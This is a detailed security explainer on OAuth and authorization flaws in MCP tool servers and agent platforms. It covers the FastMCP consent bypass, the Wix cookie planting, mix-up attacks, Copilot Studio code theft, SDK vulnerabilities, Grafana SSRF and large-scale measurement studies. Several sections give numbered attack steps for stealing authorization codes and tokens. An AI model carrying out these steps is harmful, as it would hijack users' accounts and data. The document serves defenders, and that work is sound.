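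The tester confirmed the attack only for GitHub, but the proxy's other integrations used the same callback code. The advisory therefore concludes that the flaw affected every provider that can skip its consent page. It does not treat this as a fault in the providers, since many legitimately skip the page for an application the user has already approved. The proxy has to prevent the attack because only it can distinguish one MCP client from another.

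The fix is in version 3.2.0, which FastMCP lists as released on 30 March 2026. According to Obsidian Security, the maintainers of MCP had updated the published guidance to address these risks four months earlier, on 25 November 2025.

The severity score for this flaw is less informative than it looks. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's *CVE-2026-27124* (NCSC-NL, 2026) lists a base score of 8.2 out of 10, based on ratings of no user interaction and no loss of confidentiality. But the victim has to open a link, and the attacker may then be able to read the victim's data. GitHub's advisory rates the earlier FastMCP flaw more plausibly, as requiring active user involvement and causing a high loss of confidentiality.

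### Tying the state value to a browser

An old CSRF defense prevents attackers from exploiting a consent page they approved themselves. When a user approves the page, the tool server sets a cookie in that browser and links it to the state value. When the browser returns from the calendar provider, the server checks that the state value matches the one linked to the cookie. If the attacker approves the page and Ana follows the captured address, the cookie is in the attacker's browser, not Ana's, so the tool server refuses to issue a code.

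The Model Context Protocol's guidance forbids setting this cookie before the user has approved the page. If the server set it as soon as the page opened, Ana's browser could get a valid cookie just by loading an attacker's link, even if she approved nothing. The later check would then confirm only that the same browser had opened the page.

### A planted cookie

The check relies on the assumption that a cookie in Ana's browser came from her own visit. Obsidian Security used the tool server of the website builder Wix to show how an attacker could break that assumption.

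Websites under one domain can share cookies, so a page on one subdomain of wix.com can set a cookie that the browser also sends to the others. An attacker who controls any subdomain can therefore plant a cookie for the tool server. They could do this by taking over an abandoned subdomain, running their own script on a poorly protected one, or exploiting a fault that lets them add headers to a server's responses.

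The attack then goes like this:

1. The attacker starts a flow and approves the consent page in their own browser. They keep both the cookie and the address that leads to the upstream provider.
2. They prepare a page on the subdomain that they control and send Ana the link.
3. The page plants the attacker's cookie in Ana's browser and redirects it to the captured address.
4. The upstream provider remembers Ana's consent and sends her browser back to the tool server.
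5. The tool server compares the state value with the cookie. Both came from the attacker's flow, so they match, and the code goes to the attacker.

The Wix cookie had three common protections, but none of them prevented this because they don't establish which subdomain set the cookie. "HttpOnly" stops scripts from reading a cookie, "Secure" limits it to encrypted connections, and "SameSite=Lax" restricts when the browser sends it in requests that begin on other sites. The attack also required Ana's browser to have no current cookie from a flow of her own. It usually wouldn't have one, because the cookie expired after ten minutes while the provider's record of her consent lasted longer.

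Obsidian Security simulated the takeover of a Wix subdomain rather than taking over a real one. It assumed that the subdomain was vulnerable and changed the settings on a test machine so that the subdomain's name led to Obsidian's server. The demonstration shows that the tool server would have accepted a planted cookie, but an attacker would have needed a second flaw somewhere under wix.com to plant it.

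The tool server can stop other subdomains from planting a cookie for it by starting the cookie's name with "__Host-". Browsers accept a cookie with this prefix only if it belongs to the exact host that set it. The prefix doesn't protect against a script running on the tool server's own host.

A deeper weakness is that these proxies often have no sign-in of their own. The session that starts at the consent page is anonymous, and the server can identify the user only when the browser returns from the calendar provider. A proxy that made people sign in first could compare the person who approved the client with the person whose calendar token arrived. It would reject the planted cookie even without the special prefix, if the cookie's session belonged to the attacker's account.

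### A malicious tool server sends the browser

FastMCP describes another variant in which the victim's own browser completes the whole flow, so it passes the browser check without a planted cookie.

Ana connects her assistant to a malicious tool server, perhaps one for train times. That server specifies an authorization server controlled by the attacker, which redirects her browser to the authorization page of her legitimate calendar tool server. If the calendar tool server has stored her earlier approval of this assistant, it shows no prompt. Her browser already has the approval cookie and receives a new cookie for the current flow, so the checks on both cookies succeed. The authorization code would then presumably go to Ana's assistant, which is waiting for a response from the attacker's authorization server and could send it the code.

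Here the assistant is the right client and Ana is using the right browser, but nothing links the flow she meant to start to the server that answered. In July 2026, MCP added a check on the authorization server's name to address this sort of confusion. The check works only if the calendar tool server includes its name in the response and the assistant verifies it.

By default, FastMCP now defends against this by showing the consent page every time. Ana thinks she is connecting to a train timetable, so a page that names her calendar tool server should look wrong to her, if she reads it. An operator can choose to have approvals remembered. The proxy then checks a browser header that indicates whether the visit came from another website, and shows the consent page again if it did. FastMCP calls this check a heuristic because an attacker who finds a flaw on a related site may be able to make the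 visit look as if it came from the same site.

Versions before 3.3.0 lacked even the header check, which the developers added on 15 May 2026, six weeks after they repaired the missing browser check. The security company Aikido (2026) lists versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 as vulnerable when operators had turned on remembered consent.

Two other settings each turn off both FastMCP's consent page and its browser check. One is for local testing and produces a warning. The other does so without a warning and is for operators who enforce equivalent protections elsewhere, but FastMCP doesn't verify that those protections exist. An operator who relies on the upstream provider's ordinary consent screen would reintroduce the original flaw.

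### What a proxy must do now

The July 2026 specification requires a proxy with a static client ID to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before contacting the upstream authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's guidance adds detailed requirements, most of which correspond to a step in one of the attacks above.

| Requirement for the proxy | Attack step that it blocks |
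|---|---|
| Keep a list of approved clients for each user, and check it before sending the browser upstream | A new client benefits from consent that the user gave for another |
| Show the client's name, the upstream permissions and the redirect URI on the consent page | The user approves a stranger's client without knowing where access will go |
| Protect the consent form against forged submissions | Another website submits the approval through the user's browser |
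| Forbid other websites to display the consent page in a frame | Another website disguises the approval button as something harmless |
| Accept only a redirect URI identical to the registered one | An attacker uses an approved client's ID with a different address |
| Store the state value and set its cookie only after approval | The user's browser gets a valid cookie by merely opening a link |
| Compare the state value with the cookie or session of the returning browser | The attacker approves the page and the victim finishes the flow |
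| Use each state value once and let it expire quickly | An attacker reuses a captured value or saves it for later |
| Use the "__Host-" prefix for consent cookies | An attacker plants a cookie from another subdomain |
| Sign consent cookies or keep the decision in a session on the server | An attacker makes up a record of approval |
| Tie each consent cookie to one client ID | Approval of one client counts for all of them |

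The guidance also requires "SameSite=Lax" for consent cookies. With a stricter setting, the browser would withhold the cookie when it returned from the calendar provider's website, so the legitimate flow would fail.

The guidance requires the prefix on cookies that record consent decisions, but it doesn't clearly require it on a separate cookie that holds only the state value. A proxy that uses both cookies needs the prefix on each, because the Wix attack replaced the cookie used for the state check.

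The rule about keeping a list for each user is also harder to follow than it sounds, because a proxy without its own sign-in doesn't know who the user is when it has to consult the list. The guidance allows the proxy to store decisions in cookies, so in practice it keeps a list for each browser. Ana has to approve her assistant again on a second computer, and anyone who uses her browser inherits her approvals.

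FastMCP's proxy makes one exception to the exact-match rule. For clients on the user's own machine, it lets the port number in the redirect URI vary, because many desktop assistants pick a new port each time they start. A code sent to such an address still goes to Ana's computer, so a remote attacker gains little. More seriously, earlier versions could accept redirect URIs that a client had never registered. The developers fixed this in version 3.4.3 on 5 July 2026.

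Developers can now leave much of this work to a library. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* describes one that stores the original authorization request on the server and puts only a single-use reference to it in the consent form, so a forged form can't switch the approval to another client. The library also ties the upstream state value to the browser with a "__Host-" cookie and rejects a provider's code if it arrives in a different browser. The developer still has to write the consent page and display the client's name safely, since an attacker could register a name containing code that the page would run.

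Systems other than proxies also link accounts this way. *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) demonstrates attacks on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents. The platform no longer has the flaw.

MCP's maintainers deprecated dynamic client registration in July 2026, but according to the guidance, the attack still works against proxies that support it. Operators who keep it for older clients still need every protection in the table. They should also review clients that registered before a fix, since Square's first fix left previously registered clients working.

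## How do servers know which client is asking, and how often do the checks fail?

A user can judge a consent page only by the client name and redirect URI it shows, and the client supplied both. Their reliability depends on how the authorization server learned about the client. MCP allows three ways for the server to do this, but none can prove which program is asking when that program runs on someone's own computer.

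### Three ways to introduce a client

The oldest method is manual registration, which MCP calls pre-registration. A developer signs up with the operator of the authorization server, enters the application's name and redirect URIs, and receives a client ID. The operator knows who registered the application and can turn applicants away. Parecki (2026) observes in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that this suits a closed system such as Google's, but not one in which any of thousands of clients should be able to connect to any of thousands of servers.

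In dynamic client registration, the client sends a name, a logo, contact details and redirect URIs, and the server returns a client ID and sometimes a secret. The client needs no credentials for this, so the server can't tell Ana's assistant from an impostor with the same name and logo. The ID shows only that later requests refer to the same registration. Servers also accumulate records of clients that nobody uses any more, which Duende Software's *CIMD vs DCR* calls "orphaned client records".

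Since July 2026, a client that registers this way must also declare whether it is a web application or a native one, such as a desktop program. Servers commonly treat a desktop program that doesn't declare its type as a web application and reject its redirect URI, according to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026). The declaration prevents these failed registrations, but an attacker can declare whichever type suits their own redirect URI.

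With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client ID is a web address where the developer publishes a small file containing the client's ID, name and redirect URIs. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the ID in the file exactly matches the file's address, and to accept only redirect URIs that the file lists. An attacker can't add a redirect URI to the file for Ana's assistant without gaining control of the website that hosts it.

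However, an attacker can publish a file on their own website that lists their own redirect URI. Authorization servers may restrict the domains they accept, but an OAuth proxy that accepts any domain still needs its own consent page. Fetching the file also creates a new risk, because an attacker could submit an address inside the operator's private network and make the authorization server send a request there.

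| Method | What the client ID establishes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual registration | Someone known to the operator registered this application | That the program using the ID is that application, if it can't keep a secret |
| Dynamic registration | Requests with this ID refer to the same registration | Who registered the client, and whether its name is genuine |
| Metadata document | Whoever controls the web address chose this name and these redirect URIs | That they are honest, and which local program receives a code sent to the user's own computer |

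A client that supports all three registration methods should use a manual registration if it has one, then a metadata document, and dynamic registration only as a fallback. Dynamic registration is still common. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of 2,428 remote tool servers with OAuth, or 46%, advertised it in 2026. They didn't count how many supported metadata documents, the recommended method. The standard for these documents is unfinished. The latest draft of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) was published on 2 November 2026, while MCP's July revision refers to a much earlier one.

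All three methods identify an application, not the individual agents within it. Tigera, which sells a product for controlling agents, points out that two hundred agents in one host application would share a single client identity.

### Which program is listening on localhost?

A desktop assistant usually has no public web address to receive an authorization code, so it listens on a port on Ana's computer and uses a redirect URI with the hostname "localhost", which always refers to the computer the browser is running on. The assistant's metadata document lists that URI.

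The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that another program can exploit this:

1. A malicious program on Ana's computer starts a flow using the real assistant's client ID.
2. It listens on a localhost port and gives that address as the redirect URI.
3. The authorization server fetches the real assistant's file and shows Ana the real assistant's name.
4. Ana approves, and her browser delivers the code to the malicious program.

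The file is genuine, but it can't show which program opened the port. PKCE doesn't help, because the malicious program started the flow and has the verifier.

MCP requires authorization servers to display the host name of the redirect URI and recommends a warning if a client has only localhost addresses. But the real assistant also uses localhost, so the page looks the same for it and an impostor. Servers may also require attestation, in which a trusted party vouches for the program. Parecki discusses attestation for mobile apps but lists desktop apps among the problems that metadata documents don't solve.

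This attack requires a malicious program on Ana's computer, and such a program may be able to read the assistant's stored tokens anyway. A remote attacker would find it easier to use a redirect URI on a website they control.

### How 7,973 remote servers check their callers

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, released the largest study of these checks in May 2026. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 possible tool servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 gave a valid answer. A manual check of 100 of the servers that answered found one that was not a tool server.

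| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers looked at a random selection of the 3,233 servers in the first row. Most of those were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive, so the row shouldn't be read as a count of servers leaking private data. One was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

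Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reported on 2 December that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, a higher share than in the earlier count. The figure comes from a blog and uses data from AllMCPs, not the two search engines, so the difference doesn't establish that the share rose between May and December.

### Nine flaws in 119 servers

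Zhou and colleagues then tested the OAuth servers more closely. They could automate the tests only where a client could register itself, so they started with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration. They removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication. They couldn't test another 573, because 316 were behind company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 didn't offer the registration they advertised. They also dropped seven that returned an answer without any action by the user, which left 119.

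The researchers connected to these servers through the Copilot assistant in VS Code, a code editor, and recorded the traffic. Their software matched the requests and responses that belonged to the same flow and looked for missing protections. It also sent altered requests to see whether servers would accept them. The researchers reviewed all 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325 flaws. Of the 54 false alarms, 43 arose because the software stopped following redirects after five steps and missed a later check.

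| Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Open registration: an unknown client can register any redirect URI | 114 | 95.8% |
| Missing or weak PKCE: the server accepts requests without a challenge, or with an unhashed one | 81 | 68.1% |
| Hidden redirect address: the user can't see where the code will go | 72 | 60.5% |
| Loose redirect matching: the server accepts an address that differs from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
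| Unregistered clients: the server accepts a made-up client ID | 12 | 10.1% |
| Uneven PKCE: the tool server requires it of clients but doesn't use it upstream | 12 | 10.1% |
| Tampered routing state: the server follows an altered redirect URI inside the state value | 7 | 5.9% |
| Reusable codes: an authorization code works more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| Weak state: the value is missing or predictable | 3 | 2.5% |

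These counts add up to 335. Zhou and colleagues report a total of 325 and don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the main findings.

Of the 28 servers with loose redirect matching, 15 accepted a completely different domain, which would send the code straight to an attacker. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a path that didn't exist.

### How an altered state value diverts a code

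Few servers accepted tampered routing state, but the consequences were severe. This flaw can occur only where a tool server runs a second flow with an upstream service, as 81 of the 119 did. Forty of those 81 put routing information in the upstream state value, and seven of the 40 accepted that information after the researchers changed it.

One of the seven offered tools for managing projects, running queries and changing databases. The attack on it works like this:

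1. The attacker starts a flow and captures the request that the tool server creates for the upstream identity provider.
2. They decode the state value in that request and find the redirect URI to which the tool server will later send the user's browser.
3. They replace it with an address on their own website, encode the value again and send the finished link to the victim.
4. The victim opens the link and completes the authorization at the genuine identity provider.
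5. The provider returns a code and the altered state value to the tool server's correct callback address.
6. The tool server reads the redirect URI from the state value without checking it and sends the browser there, along with the authorization code.
7. The attacker receives the code and can take over the victim's account.

The identity provider does nothing wrong in this attack. It returns the state value unchanged, as OAuth requires, and cannot detect that the value contains an address. Obsidian Security found the same fault in the unnamed server whose upstream provider had turned off its consent screen.

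Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the routing information on the tool server and sending only a random reference upstream. An attacker who changes the reference gets an error. This doesn't stop someone who has registered their own redirect URI, so the tool server still needs the browser check.

### Does every server have a flaw?

Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in all 119 servers they tested, partly because of how they chose the sample. They selected servers that let unknown clients register, then counted it as a flaw if such a client could register any redirect URI. Most open registration systems will fail that test unless the operator has added restrictions. The sample excluded the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise dynamic registration, so the 95.8% failure rate can't be generalized to them.

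Even without counting open registration, 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%) had missing or weak PKCE, a hidden redirect address, or both.

An attacker needs more than a registered address on their own website to take over an account. The victim has to open a link, and then either approve the attacker's client or use a server that skips the consent page. The combination of flaws therefore matters more than the count. Of the 119 servers, 114 had open registration and 72 hid the redirect address, so at least 67 had both flaws. On those servers, a user would have to judge the client almost entirely by a name that the attacker chose.

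The PKCE figure is less alarming than it looks, because MCP requires clients to use PKCE, and a server that also accepts requests without it doesn't weaken the ordinary flow of a client that follows the rules. In one of the study's examples, a server for editing workspace documents accepted both a substituted redirect URI and a request without PKCE. Zhou and colleagues say the stolen code was enough to get a token because PKCE was missing. Strict redirect matching would have stopped this attack, but requiring PKCE wouldn't have, because an attacker who writes the link can include their own challenge and keep the verifier.

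For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't take over real users' accounts, and they tested complete attacks only in controlled environments. They obtained nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration. One of the seven was for a server that gives coding assistants access to error reports from running applications.

### When the client answers the wrong server

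The client must also identify the authorization server. In a mix-up attack, a client sends an authorization code from a legitimate authorization server to a malicious one. Conventional applications often use a single authorization server, but an MCP client may use dozens, and each tool server specifies which one to contact.

The attack with a malicious train-timetable server, which got past FastMCP's browser check, is a mix-up. In full, it runs like this:

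1. The timetable server names an authorization server that the attacker controls.
2. The assistant opens Ana's browser there, and the attacker's server forwards the browser to the calendar's honest authorization server. The forwarded request contains the assistant's client ID, state value and PKCE challenge.
3. Ana sees a genuine page for her calendar and approves, or the honest server remembers her consent and skips the page.
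4. The honest server sends a code to the assistant's correct redirect URI.
5. The state value belongs to the flow that the assistant began with the attacker's server, so the assistant sends the code and the PKCE verifier there.
6. The attacker uses both at the honest server to get a token for Ana's calendar.

PKCE fails because the assistant hands over the verifier itself. Metadata documents make step 2 easier because they give the assistant the same public client ID at every authorization server.

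The July 2026 revision added a check between steps 4 and 5. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer, the address that identifies the authorization server it chose. The honest server includes its own issuer in the response. The client must compare the two issuers character for character before it sends the code anywhere, and in this example they would differ.

The Model Context Protocol recommends that authorization servers include the issuer in their responses but doesn't yet require it, which leaves a gap in the check. A client must reject a response without an issuer only if the server it chose had announced that it would include one. In a mix-up, that server belongs to the attacker, who can leave out the announcement. Ana is then safe only if the calendar's honest server sends its issuer. The maintainers expect to require the issuer in a future revision.

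In another OAuth defence, the client uses a different redirect URI for each authorization server, so it can tell where a response came from by the address that received it. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, the proposal behind the July check, explains why MCP didn't choose this defence. A metadata document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every authorization server a client might meet. Dynamic registration could support it, but would add considerable operational work.

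### Platforms that link many tools

Separate redirect URIs are more practical for a platform that manages its own connections. Many developers leave OAuth to such a platform, which obtains and stores the tokens for their agents. In *Back to the Future*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Luo, Wang and colleagues reported 16 vulnerabilities in these platforms. Six were mix-ups between agents, three came from agents sharing a client ID, and seven let one user of an agent capture another user's authorization.

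Earlier work by the same researchers showed that a malicious tool on a shared platform could receive codes meant for an honest tool. The attacker first had to get the malicious tool onto the platform, for example through an open marketplace. Agent-building platforms remove that obstacle because any developer can create an agent and connect it to their own tools. The attacker can then target any tool of any other agent on the platform.

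Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Their target was an agent that accepted only users from one organisation. The attacker created a separate agent and gave it sign-in addresses on a domain they controlled. When the victim clicked a link for the attacker's agent, the platform's shared token service obtained a code for the victim's own agent and sent it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanged the code for a token and signed in to the restricted agent as the victim, gaining access to its data and tools.

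Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it. The researchers recommend giving every tool within every agent a unique redirect URI, which the platform compares with the tool that began the flow. Six of the seven systems in their table were vulnerable to mix-ups between agents, and three of those six had fixes at the time of the talk. The researchers didn't choose the seven systems at random, so the talk doesn't give a failure rate for such platforms in general.

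### Flaws in the official libraries

The issuer check works only if the client recorded the correct issuer. In September 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official Python library disclosed that clients built with it could accept false information about an authorization server. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes two ways a malicious tool server could exploit this. It could name the attacker's own authorization server, or it could name the real one but give the attacker's address for exchanging codes.

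With the second route, Ana would sign in on the genuine page, and the issuer in the response would match the one on record. The client would then send its secret, the code and the PKCE verifier to the attacker. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, used the stolen values in a test to get a valid token from the real service. The client secret would stay useful to the attacker the longest, because it works until someone changes it.

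The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, but only for clients that connected over the web, used the library's OAuth functions and could reach a tool server they didn't fully control. The maintainers rated its severity 6.5 out of 10 when a person has to sign in, and 7.5 for programs that authenticate without a person. Those programs receive no browser response, so they have no issuer to compare.

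Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 make the client determine which authorization server it expects before it fetches any details. The update doesn't change anything for programs that sign in without a person until the developer names the right authorization server in the code. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Developers also need to delete stored client registrations once, because the old records aren't tied to an authorization server. The July revision requires that tie for manually and dynamically registered clients.

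Three weeks later, on 20 October, the maintainers of the official TypeScript library published five advisories, which KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) summarises. One concerned clients that sent API keys, and in some cases refresh tokens and client secrets, to other domains when they followed redirects. Another concerned servers that accepted tokens issued for a different service. The new audience check is off by default, so developers have to turn it on after updating.

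The most serious of the five could send one client's results to another, even after both had signed in. MCP matches each response to a request by a number, and the library's clients all count up from zero, so the numbers could clash if two clients shared one server object in the developer's code. The official examples for three web frameworks and for Node.js itself had shared the object this way. From version 2.3.0, the library blocks this sharing, so an affected server stops working properly until its developer changes the code.

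## What goes wrong when a tool server uses one account for everyone?

An operator can avoid OAuth proxies and stored user tokens by having the tool server use one shared service account for all requests to each service. Gurnani, in *Multi-User MCP in Production*, describes this as the easiest way for teams to start, with one token for the ticket tracker Jira, one for the chat service Slack and one for GitHub. Each person's permissions in those services then become "whatever the bot can do". An engineer's agent can read Slack channels the engineer never joined, and its Jira comments appear under the service account's name.

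### A junior analyst asks about salaries

Ben is a junior analyst at Ana's company. The company runs a tool server in front of its personnel database so staff can ask an assistant about colleagues. Everyone may look up names and job titles, but only personnel managers may see salaries. These managers use the assistant too, so the operator lets the tool server's account, hr_tools, read the whole database.

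1. Ben asks the assistant what the sales team earns.
2. The model picks a function for reading records and fills in the table and the team. The MCP client sends the call with Ben's tool-server token.
3. The tool server checks the token's signature, audience and expiry date, and all three are in order.
4. The tool server connects to the database as hr_tools and requests the salaries.
5. The database checks whether hr_tools may read that table. It may, so Ben gets the salaries.

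If Ben had connected to the database under his own name, it would have rejected his request. Nobody stole a token or sent a malicious link, and Ben may not have known that the request wasn't allowed.

An hour later, a personnel manager asks the same question. A simplified database log would look like this:

```
10:41  hr_tools  SELECT name, amount FROM salaries WHERE team = 'sales'
11:42  hr_tools  SELECT name, amount FROM salaries WHERE team = 'sales'
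```

An investigator can't tell from this log which request was improper. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes the same problem in the company's database tool server. If the server connects with a password or an identity that the cloud platform manages, the log records that account and not the user. With a delegated credential, the log records both the user and the application that connected on the user's behalf.

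This can also help someone who means harm. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* warns that a bad actor can conceal their identity by acting through a service account. The tool server's own log might show that Ben made the earlier call, but only if the server had identified him.

### Three ways to lose track of the caller

The tool server could have refused Ben even with a shared account, because it had his token. Servers fail to do this for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

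**The server does not receive the user's identity.** Microsoft's *Set up authentication for Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools* lists five ways to connect a tool server to an agent in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building agents. Only one preserves the user's identity, and even that one can stop working when the agent moves to another product. Coronado (2026) reported such a failure in *OAuth Identity Passthrough Not Supported for Foundry Agents Published to M365 Copilot*. The agent passed on each user's identity during testing. Once published to Microsoft 365 Copilot, it presented the same project identity for everyone, because Copilot used a different protocol that dropped the user's token.

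Coronado's tool server required a user's identity, so the calls failed and people saw a generic error message. This was safer than accepting the project identity, which would have given everyone the same access. A Microsoft moderator suggested, among other workarounds, sending the user's ID with the request, but warned that this is weaker than a token. If the language model fills in that ID as an ordinary argument, Ben may be able to get it to enter a manager's ID instead.

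**The server identifies the user but doesn't check what they may do.** Ben's token proved that he was allowed to use the tool server, but the server didn't check whether he was allowed to read salaries. For the server to check this, the operator would have to copy the database's permission rules into it and update both sets whenever somebody changed jobs.

**In caller identity confusion, the server checks authorization once and reuses the result for later callers.** Suppose a manager signs in and the tool server records that it is authorized. When Ben calls, the server uses the stored authorization without checking whose it is.

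A cache can cause the same mistake. If the tool server saves the answer to the manager's question and looks it up by the question alone, Ben gets her answer when he asks the same question. Microsoft's database server prevents this by rejecting any configuration that combines cached responses with per-user access. Grafana Labs fixed a related problem in its tool server for monitoring data. According to the release notes for *grafana/mcp-grafana v0.12.0*, the server now takes a user's forwarded headers into account when it looks up a cached client, "to prevent cross-user cache collisions".

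### Tracing authorization through 6,137 servers

The term caller identity confusion comes from Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, who published the largest study of the problem in March 2026. They built an analysis program, MCPAuthChecker, that examines a tool server's source code in four steps:

1. It finds the functions that an agent can call. Developers register these in different ways, so the program recognises seven patterns.
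2. It follows each function through the rest of the code to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file, contacting another service or controlling a device.
3. It looks for authorization checks along each of these paths. It records whether a check happens at startup or on every call, and whether the result depends on the caller.
4. If a path contains a check but the program can't tell whether it protects each call, the program runs the server and calls the function. If the operation succeeds without a prompt or a refusal, the program concludes that the existing authorization was enough.

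The live test in step 4 shows that a call can use existing authorization. As the researchers describe it, the test doesn't involve two users with different permissions, so it doesn't directly reproduce what happened with Ben and the manager.

Huang and colleagues found insecure authorization in 2,846 of the 6,137 servers, or 46.4%. They divide the insecure servers into three classes, and adding up their figures by category gives these totals:

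| What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|
| Performs no authorization check | 1,279 |
| Checks once, stores the result and reuses it | 242 |
| Checks while running, but relies on state in memory or checks only partially | 1,639 |

The three totals add up to more than 2,846, so some servers belong to more than one class. Only 242 clearly fit the pattern of checking once and reusing the result, although some of the 1,639 may do something similar. The 46.4% is therefore better read as a measure of weak authorization than of caller identity confusion in the narrow sense.

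The percentage also depends on whether it includes servers that the researchers did not classify. The same breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers, which leaves 737 that are neither secure nor insecure. Without those 737, 52.7% of the remaining 5,400 servers were insecure.

Popular servers weren't better protected. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 65% were insecure, compared with 52% of those with 50 stars or fewer. When the researchers checked the program against a manual review of 100 projects, they found that it missed 7.7% of the authorization logic in Python projects and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. A missed check can make a protected function look unprotected, so some of the 2,846 may be false alarms.

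Three servers in the case studies were dangerous because of what they could do on the host machine, whether or not they held an upstream credential. One passed its arguments to the version-control program Git without authenticating the caller, and an attacker could use Git's own settings to run other commands. The other two let any caller control a browser or the host's mouse and keyboard.

The closest match to Ben's case is a pair of servers, one for Slack and one for Amazon's cloud costs. Each signed in once at startup with a powerful credential and used it for every call. Anyone who could reach the Slack server could read and post messages through its account, and Slack would receive only the server's valid credential.

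### Servers meant for one person

Huang and colleagues assume the attacker can send calls to a tool server that somebody else has already authorized. This is realistic for a server on a company network, but much less so for a local server that uses standard input and output and doesn't listen on the network. The researchers reached these servers through a proxy program on their own machines and didn't test any live deployments.

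A local server that reads its owner's key at startup and uses it for every call can count as insecure in this study, even though it follows MCP's advice for local servers. If only the owner's assistant can call it, there is no second caller to confuse with the first. The 46.4% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of servers an attacker could exploit.

However, developers sometimes move local servers to the cloud. Microsoft tells them to do this if they want to use a local tool server with Microsoft Foundry, which connects only to remote ones. With one of the two hosting services Microsoft suggests, developers have to write the authentication themselves. If they don't, everyone who can reach the server acts with the original owner's key.

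A server that listens on a localhost port is also more exposed than one that uses standard input and output, because other programs on the machine can call it. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that a website may be able to call it too, through DNS rebinding, in which the site's domain name starts to resolve to the visitor's own computer.

### Grafana's made-up sessions

Grafana is open-source software that companies use to monitor their systems. Its tool server keeps a Grafana service account token in its environment and uses that token to answer questions about metrics, logs and alerts.

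In July 2026, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) disclosed that an attacker with no credentials could steal this token. The attacker could name a different Grafana address in a request header, and the server would send the token there. Grafana's fix stopped the server from sending the token to other addresses, but the server still sent requests to them.

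*Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) describes two more flaws, which the security company Pillar Security reported on 2 August. One involved session identifiers, which older versions of MCP used to link a client's requests. Grafana's server checked an identifier's format but not whether the server had issued it. In a test, a caller with no credentials made up an identifier, got the list of available functions and used one to send a request to Grafana. The request arrived with the service account's token attached.

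An operator could mistake the format check for access control, but anyone could pass it. Grafana acknowledged that the server had shipped without caller authentication, and said it considered adding authentication a security improvement rather than a vulnerability fix. Either way, any caller who could reach the server had the service account's permissions.

The other flaw is CVE-2026-19516. According to Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026), a caller could still choose a request's destination, method, path and body, and could read the response. The service-account token was no longer at risk, but the server could reach internal systems that the caller couldn't. In Pillar Security's test, the server fetched dummy credentials from a simulated version of a cloud metadata service, which supplies temporary credentials to programs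 running on a cloud machine.

Grafana rated this flaw 9.1 out of 10, assuming an attacker with low privileges. An attacker needed no privileges on a server that didn't authenticate callers. Fogel reports no attacks on real deployments, and the server's 1.9 million downloads don't show how many copies outsiders could reach.

Version 1.1.0, released on 10 August, removed the header and added a token for callers to present. The release notes, Grafana Labs' *grafana/mcp-grafana v1.1.0*, describe this token as optional. If an operator doesn't set one, a server open to the network still starts and only logs a security error. If the operator does set one, all callers present the same token and use the same service account, so it keeps strangers out but doesn't distinguish between employees. Grafana told Pillar Security the token was a short-term measure until the server supported OAuth.

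### From sessions to handles

A valid session identifier doesn't prove that the person using it owns the session. *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), a July 2026 entry in the OSV vulnerability database, describes how MCP's official Python library failed to check ownership. The library authenticated each request but looked up the session by its identifier alone. A user who obtained someone else's identifier, perhaps from a log, could send requests in that person's session and, with the newer web transport, read the results.

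Version 1.27.2 of the library records who opened each session and refuses requests from anyone else. By default it may record only the client, so operators of hosted assistants, where many users share a client ID, have to make sure it also records the user. According to GCVE (2026), a similar flaw in MCP's Ruby library let anyone with a valid session identifier intercept the data a server was streaming to that session's user.

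The July 2026 revision removed sessions and the header that carried their identifiers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, explains that applications had never agreed on what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one for as long as they ran. A server that checked its user only at the start of a session might therefore have checked on every call with one application and once a week with another.

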